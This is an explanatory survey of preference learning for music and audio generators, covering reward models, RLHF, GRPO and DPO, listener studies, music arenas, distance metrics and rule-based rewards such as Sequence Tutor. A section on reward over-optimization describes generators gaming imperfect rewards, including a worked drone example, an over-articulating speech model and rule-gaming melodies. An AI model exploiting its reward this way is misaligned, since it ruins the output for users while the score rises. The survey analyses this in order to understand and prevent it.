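# Preference Learning for Music and Audio Generation Models

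## What is preference learning for music and audio generators?

Music and audio generators are neural networks that turn a text description, and sometimes lyrics or a reference recording, into sound. Developers first train them to imitate a large collection of recordings. In a second stage, called preference learning, developers collect people's judgments of which outputs they like better, or scores from programs that substitute for those judgments, and use them to make the generator produce more outputs like the ones that did well. The approach came to audio from language models, where engineers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

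Imitating recordings is not enough to make a music generator produce what listeners prefer. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024), which introduced the first music generator tuned on human feedback, notes that a retro guitar solo and a techno-pop beat both satisfy the prompt "upbeat workout music." A generator that imitates recordings can produce either, as well as dull versions of each, because its training objective measures only how probable it makes the recordings in the training set, not whether a listener would choose the result. Random sampling adds to the problem. Users want melody and performance to vary between attempts, but sampling also varies the quality of the music and how well it fits the prompt.

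In *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, Herremans and Roy (2025) argue that music is harder to align than text or images because it has no counterpart to factual accuracy or visual fidelity. This slightly overstates the contrast, since there is no formula for a good poem either, but developers of music generators can check very little of their models' output against a correct answer.

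### The generators

How a preference method works depends on what the generator produces internally before any sound comes out.

An autoregressive model of audio tokens works like a language model. Its vocabulary comes from a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into discrete tokens and converts them back into sound. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) work through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its codec divides the waveform into 50 frames per second and represents each frame with four tokens, each from a table of 2,048 entries. The model must therefore predict 200 tokens per second of music, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to these tokens gives the probability of the whole clip, which several preference methods need.

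Latent diffusion and flow-matching models work on a compressed, continuous version of the audio called the latent. For diffusion, developers add random noise to the latents of real recordings and train a network to predict that noise. To generate audio, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Flow matching trains the network to predict a velocity instead. If h is a clean latent and ε is a sample of noise, the straight path from noise to music is (1 − t)ε + th as t goes from 0 to 1, and the velocity along it is h − ε. Each generation step updates the whole excerpt at once. The probability of a finished clip is hard to compute with these models, so methods that need it must use a substitute.

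Symbolic models generate notes, as MIDI events or text notation, and a synthesizer or musician then produces the sound. Acoustic quality is therefore barely a factor, and a program can read the harmony directly from the score. NotaGen, one of Herremans and Roy's examples, generates classical sheet music and had its own preference-learning stage. Many recent song systems combine a token model, which plans the song, with a diffusion or flow model, which renders it as audio.

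### Three things to get right

Cideron and colleagues judge a generated clip on three criteria: text adherence (whether it matches the prompt), acoustic quality (whether it sounds clean and well produced) and musicality (whether it is appealing as music). A clip can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a clean recording of a slow string quartet may be lovely but doesn't fit the prompt "upbeat workout music".

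Text adherence is how well a clip matches its prompt, so its score has to depend on both. Developers usually use an embedding model, which maps text and audio to vectors in the same space, and take the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the clip's vector as the score. Acoustic quality depends only on the clip. To score it, developers ask listeners to rate how clean clips sound, ignoring whether the music is good, and train a model to predict those ratings.

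Musicality is harder to measure because the prompt rarely specifies it. Earlier attempts to define it with rules from music theory mostly covered narrow domains such as classical piano and, according to Cideron and colleagues, only partly matched human preferences. The direct alternative is to ask people which of two clips they prefer. Some developers still try to avoid collecting these judgments. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a method for flow-matching music models, uses a score from a network that learned its representation of audio without human labels. That score made rhythm steadier, but steady rhythm is only one part of musicality.

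### From choices to scores

A pile of choices between clips is not yet something a training algorithm can maximize. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each clip a score r and assumes that the chance of a listener preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score difference of 0.405 gives 60%, since exp(−0.405) is about 0.667 and 1/1.667 is 0.6. Differences of 1.1 and 2.2 give about 75% and 90%. The scores have no natural zero, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged.

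A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores. It is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as the winner, to minimize −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). The loss is 0.51 when the winner's score is 0.405 higher than the loser's and 0.92 when it is 0.405 lower, so the correction is stronger in the second case. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a multilingual song generator, describes three reward models of this kind, for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt alignment, each with its own prompts and human annotations.

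The formula gives each clip a single score, so it can't represent disagreement between groups of listeners, which matters for music. Suppose half of all listeners strongly prefer the guitar solo and the other half the techno-pop beat. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the best-fitting margin is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference.

### Reward, minus a price for drifting

In practice, developers use the reward model to tune the generator for high average reward, while penalizing it for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference tuning. In their systematic review, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a constraint of this kind in virtually all the modern work they read.

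Write p_θ(x | c) for the probability that the tuned generator gives to clip x under prompt c, and p_ref(x | c) for the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximize, on average over prompts,

expected reward − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The expected reward is the mean of r(x, c) over clips from the tuned generator. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mean of log(p_θ / p_ref) over those clips. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

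This problem has an exact solution, which Herremans and Roy also give:

p_best(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by substituting it back into the objective, which for a given prompt becomes β log Z(c) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_best). The log Z(c) term does not depend on the tuned generator, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p_θ equals p_best.

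Preference tuning ideally reweights the clips a generator could already produce, so a clip that the reference model could never produce stays impossible at any β. Suppose a toy generator produces only the guitar solo and the techno-pop beat, equally often, and the solo's score is 0.405 higher. At β = 1, the tuned generator plays the solo 60% of the time, which matches the share of listeners who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the solo becomes exp(4.05), or about 57, times as likely as the beat and makes up 98% of the output. At β = 10, it makes up 51%. A weak penalty on drifting from the reference model can therefore turn a mild majority preference into nearly uniform output.

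Computing p_best directly is infeasible for real music because Z(c) is a sum over every possible clip, and a 30-second MusicGen clip has 2,048^6,000 possible token sequences. The training methods approximate p_best without computing that sum.

### Policy gradients, GRPO and DPO

Policy-gradient methods work by trial and error. The generator (the "policy") produces a clip, and the reward model scores it. The update then changes the log-probability of the clip's tokens in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, which is a second network's running estimate of the expected reward. If the baseline is 0.5, a clip that scores 0.7 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.3 becomes less likely. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The KL penalty enters the same calculation. The method doesn't need a derivative of the reward or of the sampling process,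 so it works with a score that exists only once the clip is finished. Cideron and colleagues used REINFORCE, the simplest version. A common refinement, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much a single update can change the generator's probabilities. Herremans and Roy list unstable training and heavy computation as drawbacks of this form of RLHF.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The generator produces a group of clips for one prompt, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

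advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage then scales each clip's update. Four clips with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four clips with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 get the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones, which is a concern when the reward model's error is larger than the difference. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes using GRPO on a generator of speech, music and sound effects, with 16 candidates per instruction and a small β, so clipping is the main restraint on how far the generator changes. GRPO can use rewards from any source. In *Audio-R1* (2026), which is about models that reason over audio rather than generate it, a fixed rule compares each response with a known correct answer. A generated song has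 no correct answer, so the quality of the reward model limits how well GRPO can work.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. It starts by turning the exact solution around to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, c) = β log(p_best(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β log Z(c)

Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a winner and a loser from the same prompt, and the intractable β log Z(c) cancels, because both clips share it. With the tuned generator in the place of p_best, the loss for one pair is

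−log σ(β log(p_θ(winner) / p_ref(winner)) − β log(p_θ(loser) / p_ref(loser)))

At β = 0.1, the generator encodes a 60% preference when its log-ratio is 4.05 higher for the winner than for the loser. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while the winner becomes less probable, provided the loser's probability falls faster. Diffusion models lack these probabilities and need a modified loss.

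DPO is appealing because it can work with a small, fixed set of preference pairs. For the song generator in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), the developers took about 500 prompts, made four caption-and-lyrics versions of each, and generated four candidates per version. Music experts ranked the candidates, and the developers kept the pair with the widest gap from each group of four, which gave about 2,000 training pairs. The drawback is that a fixed set has no examples of mistakes the generator starts making only after tuning, unless developers collect more.

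It is unclear which method works best for music. Broukhim and colleagues cite no direct comparison for music, but they report one for speech. In that comparison, PPO gave the largest gain after a single round, while DPO, which takes little enough compute to repeat, kept improving through its third round and got worse in the fourth.

### Reward over-optimization

All these methods make the generator produce more of whatever the reward or the preference data favour, including errors. Reward over-optimization, or reward hacking, means raising a reward past the point where it tracks what people want. The exact solution shows how this happens. Suppose the reference model produces a loud, pointless drone once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores the drone 2 points above all other outputs, which receive equal scores. At β = 1, the ideal tuned generator produces the drone about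 seven times as often, which is still less than once in 1,000 clips. At β = 0.2, the drone makes up 69% of the output, which raises the average reward but ruins the music.

Real cases of reward hacking look less extreme. Broukhim and colleagues describe a speech synthesizer that developers tuned partly to produce words a speech recognizer could transcribe correctly. It slowed down and over-articulated, which made it sound less natural. They add that few of the papers in their review mention reward hacking explicitly, though it presumably affects all of them. The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but it penalizes distance from the reference model whether that distance comes from better music or from an exploited error. A rising score also doesn't establish that the music has improved if the program that computes the score also supplied the reward. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn of overfitting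 to a judge that developers use both to train a generator and to grade it.

### How much work there is

Broukhim and colleagues examined about 500 papers for their review of November 2025 and found only 30, or 6%, that applied preference learning to audio. Half of the 30 deal with recognizing emotion, mostly in speech. The review's table of tasks lists three papers on music generation and one on generating general sound from text. (The counts are slightly untidy: the review gives nine papers on audio generation overall, and the rows of the table add up to eight.)

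These figures were probably too low even when they appeared. The search, run on 19 March 2025, covered six machine-learning, speech and acoustics venues but not ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval. It included only preprints in the top fifth by citations, which disadvantages recent work. One reviewer did all the screening.

In 2026, preference learning is common among new song generators. Modrzejewski and colleagues count 11 systems with a preference or reinforcement learning stage among the 25 song generators in their comparison that first came out in 2025 and 2026. That 44% can't be compared with the earlier 6% to estimate growth, because it is a share of systems in a curated table, while the 6% was a share of papers from a keyword search. They attribute the stage's popularity to the fact that listeners easily notice a wrong lyric or an unstable voice, but developers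 struggle to specify either in a training loss. Their table of 22 instrumental text-to-music systems marks no preference stage, though it omits tuned versions of existing generators such as MusicRL. For general sound, *VoxAudio* (2026) lists several preference methods and notes that most optimize a single score for meaning.

Preference learning has also become possible with fewer resources. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes an entry to a competition for models of at most 500 million parameters. The entry's developers fine-tuned the generator on the top tenth of its own outputs, then ran a short DPO-style pass on about 2,000 pairs. Their reward model was trained on open collections of music preferences, whereas the 300,000 user choices used for MusicRL remain private.

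## How do we find out which generated music listeners prefer?

Researchers play generated clips to listeners and ask them to rate or compare the clips. In a rating test, each listener gives a clip a number, usually from 1 to 5, and the average of the listeners' ratings is the clip's mean opinion score (MOS). In a pairwise test, a listener hears two clips and chooses one. Automatic metrics are cheaper than either test, but researchers can only learn whether a metric works by checking it against listeners' judgments.

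### Ratings and choices

A rating describes one clip on its own, so researchers can compare clips that nobody heard side by side. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) lists several public collections of ratings. MusicEval has more than 13,000 expert ratings of 2,748 clips from 31 generators, or about five per clip. In SongEval, 16 professionals rated 2,399 songs for coherence, memorability, naturalness, clarity and musicality.

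Averaging ratings assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. Suppose a strict listener would give clip A a 2 and clip B a 3, while a generous one would give them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer B. But if the strict listener rates only B and the generous one rates only A, A wins by 4 to 3. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a reward model for music, adds that one person's scale drifts between sessions. It expects this to be worse for music, where taste matters so much, though the studies it cites on drift are about speech.

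A pairwise choice avoids the problem because each listener only compares the two clips with each other, but it loses information. Someone who slightly prefers A casts the same vote as someone who can't stand B. The vote also doesn't show whether the melody, the sound quality or the genre decided it, or whether both clips were bad.

### How many votes are enough?

Suppose a tuned generator wins 60 of 100 comparisons with its reference model. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The tuned generator could be much better or hardly better at all. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so at the same win rate, 400 comparisons narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%, and about 2,300 narrow it to 58% to 62%.

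Testing many versions makes lucky results more likely. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a generator in 100 comparisons each and publishes only the best win rate, it will be 7 or 8 points too high on average.

A leaderboard has to combine votes on many different pairs of systems. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, with one score per system instead of one per clip. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so two systems that never met can still be ranked through the opponents they share. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale and change after every vote:

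new R_A = R_A + K · (S_A − 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)))

R_A and R_B are the current ratings, S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets the step size. With K = 8, a system gains 4 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 7.3 for beating one rated 400 points higher. A rating lead of about 70 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 60%. The ratings depend slightly on the order of the votes, which is undesirable when the order is arbitrary. Fitting all the votes at once avoids this.

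### AIME

Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, built the AIME dataset from a survey of about 2,500 people. Twelve systems generated music from text descriptions, each made of three tags from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of 55,000 recordings. The survey used 100 of these descriptions and added the matching real recording for each, giving 13 sources and 78 possible pairings, with 100 comparisons per pairing.

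For these comparisons, listeners chose which clip they preferred and which one the tags described better. This produced 7,800 preference answers and 7,800 text-match answers, which together make up the 15,600 pairs used for TuneJury. Listeners heard ten seconds of each clip and could not declare a tie.

Two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator, ranked first and second in listener preference, and its competitor Udio ranked third. All three ranked above the real recordings. The Bradley–Terry scores range from 1.184 for Suno v3.5 to −1.366 for AudioLDM 2 Large, an open diffusion model, which implies that Suno v3.5 would win 93% of comparisons between them. Suno v3.5 would win only 56% of comparisons with Suno v3, which scored 0.958, and 100 direct votes could not reliably detect a difference that small. Grötschla and colleagues accessed the commercial systems in mid-2024, so the ranking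 is now of historical interest.

*TuneJury* reports that the real recordings won about 59% of their comparisons in the tenth of AIME set aside for testing, while the two Suno versions won 67% to 69% of theirs. These figures combine the answers to the two questions. Each source appears in at least 200 of the test comparisons, so the margin of error on the 59% is up to 7 points either way.

Kim and colleagues describe the human recordings as mostly amateur work under open licences, so we can't conclude from the survey that Suno had overtaken professional musicians. For long tracks, the survey used the ten seconds with the highest average energy. This avoids silence, but it removes the build-up to a loud passage and everything that follows it.

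### MusicPrefs

A single preference question mixes sound quality, musical appeal and the match with the prompt. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*. For their MusicPrefs dataset, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare clips twice, once for fidelity (close to what this report calls acoustic quality) and once for musicality. The workers did not see the prompts, so text adherence could not influence their answers.

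The two answers matched in only 61% of pairs. Workers declared a tie in 25% of fidelity judgments and 19% of musicality judgments. Huang and colleagues then dropped the ties.

MusicPrefs contains about 183,000 clips from seven open generators, but people judged only 2,520 pairs, so at most 3% of the clips were judged. Each pair of systems has 120 comparisons before ties are removed. The three sizes of MusicGen ranked first to third, in order of size, while Stable Audio Open, the newest system, came fifth.

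Huang and colleagues had two more workers judge 126 of the pairs to check how consistent people were. They report a majority in 88% of cases for musicality and 76% for fidelity. If a majority means that at least two of three people chose the same option out of A, B and tie, three people guessing at random would reach a majority 78% of the time. By that measure, the workers agreed somewhat on musicality but hardly at all on fidelity.

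The two datasets also rank some systems differently. Riffusion, an early open diffusion model, came last in MusicPrefs, well behind the small and medium versions of MusicGen, but in AIME it was barely ahead of both. The surveys used different prompts and listeners, and AIME's listeners heard shorter excerpts chosen for their energy in some cases, so a system's rank in one survey may not carry over to another.

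### Music Arena

One-off surveys go out of date as new generators appear. Music Arena, a project of the Generative Creativity Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, collects votes continuously. Visitors type a prompt, hear two anonymous results and vote. In return, they use the generators for free.

In *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025), a language model (GPT-4o at launch) first checks each prompt and rejects it if it contains references to copyrighted music, culturally insensitive themes or explicit content. Profanity is acceptable in a heavy metal song but not in a nursery rhyme. Conference slides on the platform (Chiang, Saito and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a request for a pop song in the style of Taylor Swift, which the model refuses because it names a real artist.

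The language model then converts an accepted prompt into structured fields for whether the music should be instrumental, how long it should last, and any lyrics the user supplied. The platform needs these fields because some generators cannot generate vocals, some accept a duration, and some need lyrics written in advance. It picks two suitable systems at random and delivers their tracks together once both have finished, so that the faster system gets no advantage. If a song generator needs lyrics and the user gave none, GPT-4o writes them, so votes on those songs may partly reflect GPT-4o's lyrics.

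Users must listen to at least four seconds of each track before choosing A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Afterwards they see the names of the systems and can write comments. They can also download the track they preferred, which gives them a small incentive not to declare a tie. The platform records when they press play and pause, but it can't detect jumps within a track.

In one published example, the user asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself. One system returned more than three minutes of music and the other returned 30 seconds. The user played the long track for about 49 seconds in total, played the short one to the end, and voted for the long one. In the comments, the user called it a close decision because the winner had much better sound but not quite the requested style, while the loser had lyrics the user liked, which GPT-4o had written. A table of wins and losses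 would omit the track lengths, listening times and comments.

Chiang and colleagues also report that, in the listening logs, the median listening time for the first track is three times that for the second. They don't say whether track order also affects the vote, but it easily could.

The project's policy is to publish its data every month, including audio where licences allow it. A scrambled identifier replaces each user's internet address, so researchers can follow one person's votes without learning who that person is. The planned leaderboard would show each system's training data and speed beside its score. Speed is the number of seconds of music generated per second of waiting, so a system that makes a 30-second clip in three seconds has a speed of 10.

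Votes have come in slowly. The latest published counts, which Kim and colleagues give in *TuneJury*, run to April 2026:

| Period | Published count |
|---|---|
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 2,039 comparisons |
| February and March 2026 | 799 comparisons with a clear winner |
| April 2026 | 674 comparisons, including ties and "both are bad" |

That makes at least 3,512 comparisons in ten months. TuneJury's training data include 14 systems from the first period, and the later data include 11. Those 11 systems can form 55 pairings, so the 799 clear votes from February and March average fewer than 15 per pairing.

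In April, 25.4% of votes were "both are bad" and 9.9% were ties. Kim and colleagues suggest that the generators had become closer in quality. This would explain the ties, but "both are bad" was much more common, which suggests that many users liked neither result. A Bradley–Terry score can't show this because it only reflects which generator beat which.

Individual votes are also hard to reproduce. Two members of the TuneJury team judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the original votes. They matched the recorded choice on 19 and 21 pairs, and agreed with each other on 26. The sample is tiny, and two colleagues may well have similar taste.

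### An arena with selected voters

Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second music arena, run by a company that compares AI models. The public can vote there, but under the rules in force in October 2026 only votes from the company's own vetted evaluators count towards the rankings. This makes the rankings harder to manipulate, at the price of relying on listeners the company has chosen. (A later section looks at who the voters are in the main datasets.)

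The tracks last about three minutes, and evaluators must hear at least ten seconds of each. Artificial Analysis ranks instrumental music and songs separately, and also by genre, and reports a 95% interval for every score. Song generators must write their own lyrics, so this arena tests songwriting as well as sound. Music Arena tries to include a wider range of systems by supplying what they lack, but this makes its comparisons less clean.

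### Can a distance replace the listeners?

Listening tests take time and money, so researchers often report how closely a set of generated clips resembles a set of real recordings. An embedding model turns each clip into a vector, and a formula compares the two sets of vectors. The resulting score describes the generated set as a whole, so it can't be used to identify the best clip.

The standard measure is Fréchet audio distance (FAD). It treats each cloud as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread:

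FAD = |μ_gen − μ_ref|² + trace(Σ_gen + Σ_ref − 2(Σ_gen Σ_ref)^½)

In one dimension, FAD is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the embedding measured only tempo, and the reference set were half slow ballads at −1 and half fast dance tracks at +1. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator whose tempos follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FAD of zero, even though much of its music has a medium tempo, which never occurs in the reference set.

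MAUVE audio divergence (MAD), which Huang and colleagues introduced, makes no such assumption about shape. It uses embeddings from MERT, a music model trained without human labels. MAD groups the clips into clusters and calculates what share of each set falls into each cluster. The MAUVE score summarizes how much the two lists of shares overlap by blending them in different proportions and measuring how far each list lies from the blend. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, and MAD is its negative logarithm, so a MAD of 0 is a perfect match and a MAUVE of 0.5 gives a MAD of 0.69. In the tempo example, clusters for slow, moderate and fast music would reveal the difference that FAD misses.

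Huang and colleagues chose the components of MAD by testing them on music they had deliberately damaged. They added noise, altered the pitch and timing of notes, cut off MusicGen's access to most of what it had just generated, or reduced the variety of prompts. A good metric should rank the results by the amount of damage. They measured how well each metric did this with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs ranked in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. MAD averaged 0.84 and standard FAD averaged 0.49.

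Agreement with listeners was lower. The seven systems in MusicPrefs form 21 pairs. MAD ranks 17 of them in the same order as listeners did (τ = 0.62), while FAD matches listeners on 12 (τ = 0.14), which is close to chance. All four of MAD's errors involve Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranks first. Huang and colleagues call MAD's result statistically significant, but the p-value in their table is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. MAD looks better than FAD here, but seven systems are too few to be sure.

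FAD matches listeners' preferences better in AIME than in MusicPrefs. Grötschla and colleagues tried several embeddings, and FAD agreed best with listeners when it used a music-trained version of CLAP, an embedding model for text and audio. By their published scores, this form of FAD agrees with the listeners on 56 of the 65 pairs of systems that the listeners' scores separate. In MusicPrefs, FAD with CLAP embeddings did no better than standard FAD. Leaving out the strong commercial systems in AIME still gives agreement on 28 of 35 pairs, so they are not the main reason for the difference. The reference recordings, prompts and listeners also differed, and we can't tell from the two studies which of these mattered.

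The metrics also disagree with one another. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) compared five music generators and found significant inconsistencies between metrics, including MAD and kernel audio distance. When Kim and colleagues kept the clip with the highest TuneJury reward out of 32 from the medium MusicGen, the choice of metric determined whether the results looked better or worse: FAD with CLAP embeddings improved from 0.411 to 0.372, FAD with MERT embeddings worsened from 3.88 to 4.60, and MAD, which also uses MERT, improved from 1.347 to 1.217.

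A more basic problem with using any of these distances to measure preference is that listeners may not like the reference recordings best. In AIME, listeners liked three generators better than the recordings. A generator that sounded exactly like the recordings would therefore have a perfect distance, but listeners would still like Suno better.

### Testing a tuned generator

To find out whether preference tuning worked, researchers should play clips from the tuned generator and its reference model to people whose judgments were not used to train the reward. If the same people provide both the training data and the final judgments, the generator may win because it fits their particular taste. Listeners should not know which system made which clip, and the order should be random because Music Arena's users spend much less time on the second track.

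A clip can seem better just because it is louder, so comparisons need to control for loudness. Artificial Analysis turns each whole track up or down towards −16 LUFS, a standard unit of perceived loudness. It limits the increase to prevent distortion, so some tracks stay a little quieter. Clips should also be the same length, unless the test is meant to reward longer music. Even well-matched comparisons leave out some uses of music. Modrzejewski and colleagues mention design studies with music therapists whose requirements do not show up in such tests.

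The number of prompts matters as much as the number of votes. Suppose the tuned generator's true win rate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten prompts, the choice of prompts alone adds an uncertainty of about 12 points either way, however many people vote. With 100 prompts, this uncertainty falls to about 4 points.

Researchers should let listeners declare a tie and report how many ties there were. With 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, the win rate is 67% if they drop the ties and 60% if they count each tie as half a win. Forcing listeners to choose would split the ties about evenly and also give a win rate of about 60%, but readers wouldn't learn that listeners had no clear preference in 40% of the comparisons.

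## Can the rules of music theory serve as a reward?

Rules of music theory can serve as a reward when a generator outputs notes rather than audio. They work well for correcting faults that a program can detect, such as a melody stuck on one pitch, but they are poor at distinguishing a good melody from a dull one. Symbolic melody models were the first music generators that researchers tuned with rewards, because a program can read keys, intervals and repetitions from the notes without listeners or a model of audio.

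### Sequence Tutor

The best-known early system was RL Tuner, from Magenta, Google's research project on machine learning in the arts. Magenta announced it in *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), and Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) described the full method in *Sequence Tutor*, which also became the system's later name. Its melodies are primitive by current standards, but it already had the parts of a modern preference stage: a frozen reference model, a reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

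Jaques and colleagues extracted single-line melodies from 30,000 MIDI songs and trained a small recurrent network, which processes a melody one step at a time, to predict the next note. It was right 92% of the time on melodies it had not seen. But when it generated its own melodies, 63.3% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. A network can predict real melodies well and still repeat itself this way, because when it generates a melody it continues from its own output and its mistakes accumulate.

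They then wrote rules based on a textbook by Gauldin, cited as *A practical approach to eighteenth-century counterpoint*. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolve large leaps, have a single highest and a single lowest note, prefer harmonious intervals, play short motifs and repeat them, and avoid repeating one note too often. It should also not resemble itself too closely when shifted by one, two or three beats. The points vary widely between rules. A melody loses 100 points for each excessively repeated note but gains only 3, awarded at the end, for a unique highest or lowest note.

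The training method is deep Q-learning. A second network, the Q-network, estimates the value of each possible next note, meaning all the reward that will follow if the melody continues with it. When the generator adds note a to melody s, giving the longer melody s′, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

log p(a | s) + r(s, a) / c + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here p is the frozen reference model's probability for the note, r is the number of rule points, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next note. A slowly updated copy of the Q-network computes this last value, so the target changes gradually. Jaques and colleagues set both c and the discount γ to 0.5.

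Suppose the reference model gives a note a probability of 20%, the note earns one rule point, and the best continuation is worth 1. The target is then −1.61 + 2 + 0.5 = 0.89. If the note is instead an excessive repetition, the rule term is −200, which no probability under the reference model can offset.

The log p term rewards notes that are likely in real melodies, but it is only half of a KL penalty. With this term alone, the best strategy is always to play the highest-valued note. The other half subtracts the tuned model's log-probability, which favours spreading probability across several notes. Jaques and colleagues include it in a version called Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all possible next notes. Ψ-learning maximizes expected reward / c − KL, which is the objective from the first section with c in place of β. Another version,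 G-learning, has the same objective but stores the reference model's probabilities separately and multiplies them in during generation.

A control run shows why the reference model matters. When Jaques and colleagues trained a model on the rules alone, the average log-probability of its notes under the reference model fell to −3.65, or 2.6% per note, the same figure that choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give.

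They generated 100,000 melodies with each model and counted how well the notes followed the rules:

| Measure | Before tuning | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessively repeated run | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of large leaps that resolve | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
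| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The repetition nearly vanished, but the melodies followed some other rules less often than before. About three-quarters of the notes now belonged to what the program counted as a motif, but hardly any motif returned, so the melodies introduced musical ideas without developing them. Fewer melodies had a unique highest note, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small reward. The discount may also have contributed, because at γ = 0.5 a reward ten notes away counts for about a thousandth of its size and so has little effect on which note the Q-network chooses.

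In the listening test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. All three tuned versions scored significantly higher than the untuned model, and the Q and Ψ versions scored higher than the G version. People evidently prefer a melody that doesn't get stuck. It is unclear whether following the other rules also makes them like a melody more, because the untuned model was such a weak baseline.

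### Full marks for a dull melody

Suppose a program gives one point for each of three rules a melody follows: every note is in C major, the melody starts on C, and no pitch sounds more than twice in a row. The melody C D C D C D C D scores three points. The opening of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy", moved to C major, is E E F G G F E D C C D E E D D, which scores only two because it starts on E. With β = 0.5, the ideal tuned generator would multiply the odds of the dull melody against Beethoven's by exp(2), or about 7.4.

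We could add a rule that a melody must use at least five different pitches, but a scale that runs repeatedly from C up to G and back would then earn the full reward. Jaques and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their method to generate chemical formulas. The model could earn a high reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter formula N or by writing a long string of carbon atoms. They therefore penalized formulas shorter than any in the training data and runs of carbon longer than any in that data.

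In *RL-Duet*, Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can write a complete list of rules for music, and that existing rules are hard to balance. Some penalize a flat melodic line and so favour random jumps, while others encourage repetition. Sequence Tutor's rules conflict in this way. One rewards repeating a motif, but immediately repeating a short motif makes the melody resemble itself a few beats later, which another rule penalizes.

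The right balance also depends on the style and can change within a piece. A rule against notes outside the key penalizes the blues, and a rule against repeated notes penalizes "One Note Samba". *Automated composition of Galician Xota* adapts RL Tuner to a single folk style, which is a sensible use of rules because the style is narrow enough to describe. Rules from a book on eighteenth-century counterpoint are poorly suited to be a general reward for music.

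### RL-Duet

Jiang and colleagues wanted a program that improvises a second part while a person plays the first. It has to choose each note without knowing what the person will play next, and it can't go back to correct a note. They took most of the reward from neural networks trained on Bach chorales. Each network masks part of a chorale and estimates the probability of the hidden notes from the rest. One kind uses only the preceding notes in both parts, and another uses the notes before and after the hidden ones. A third uses only the machine's part, to measure its continuity, and a fourth uses only the human part, to measure the harmony. They average the probabilities from six such networks to score each generated note. They used several because a single network may give a high score to an unpleasant passage, and the others are unlikely to make the same error.

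They kept one rule from Sequence Tutor, a penalty of 1 for excessive repetition. The learned rewards may not deal with repetition reliably, because a model that predicts music well can still favour repeating the last note.

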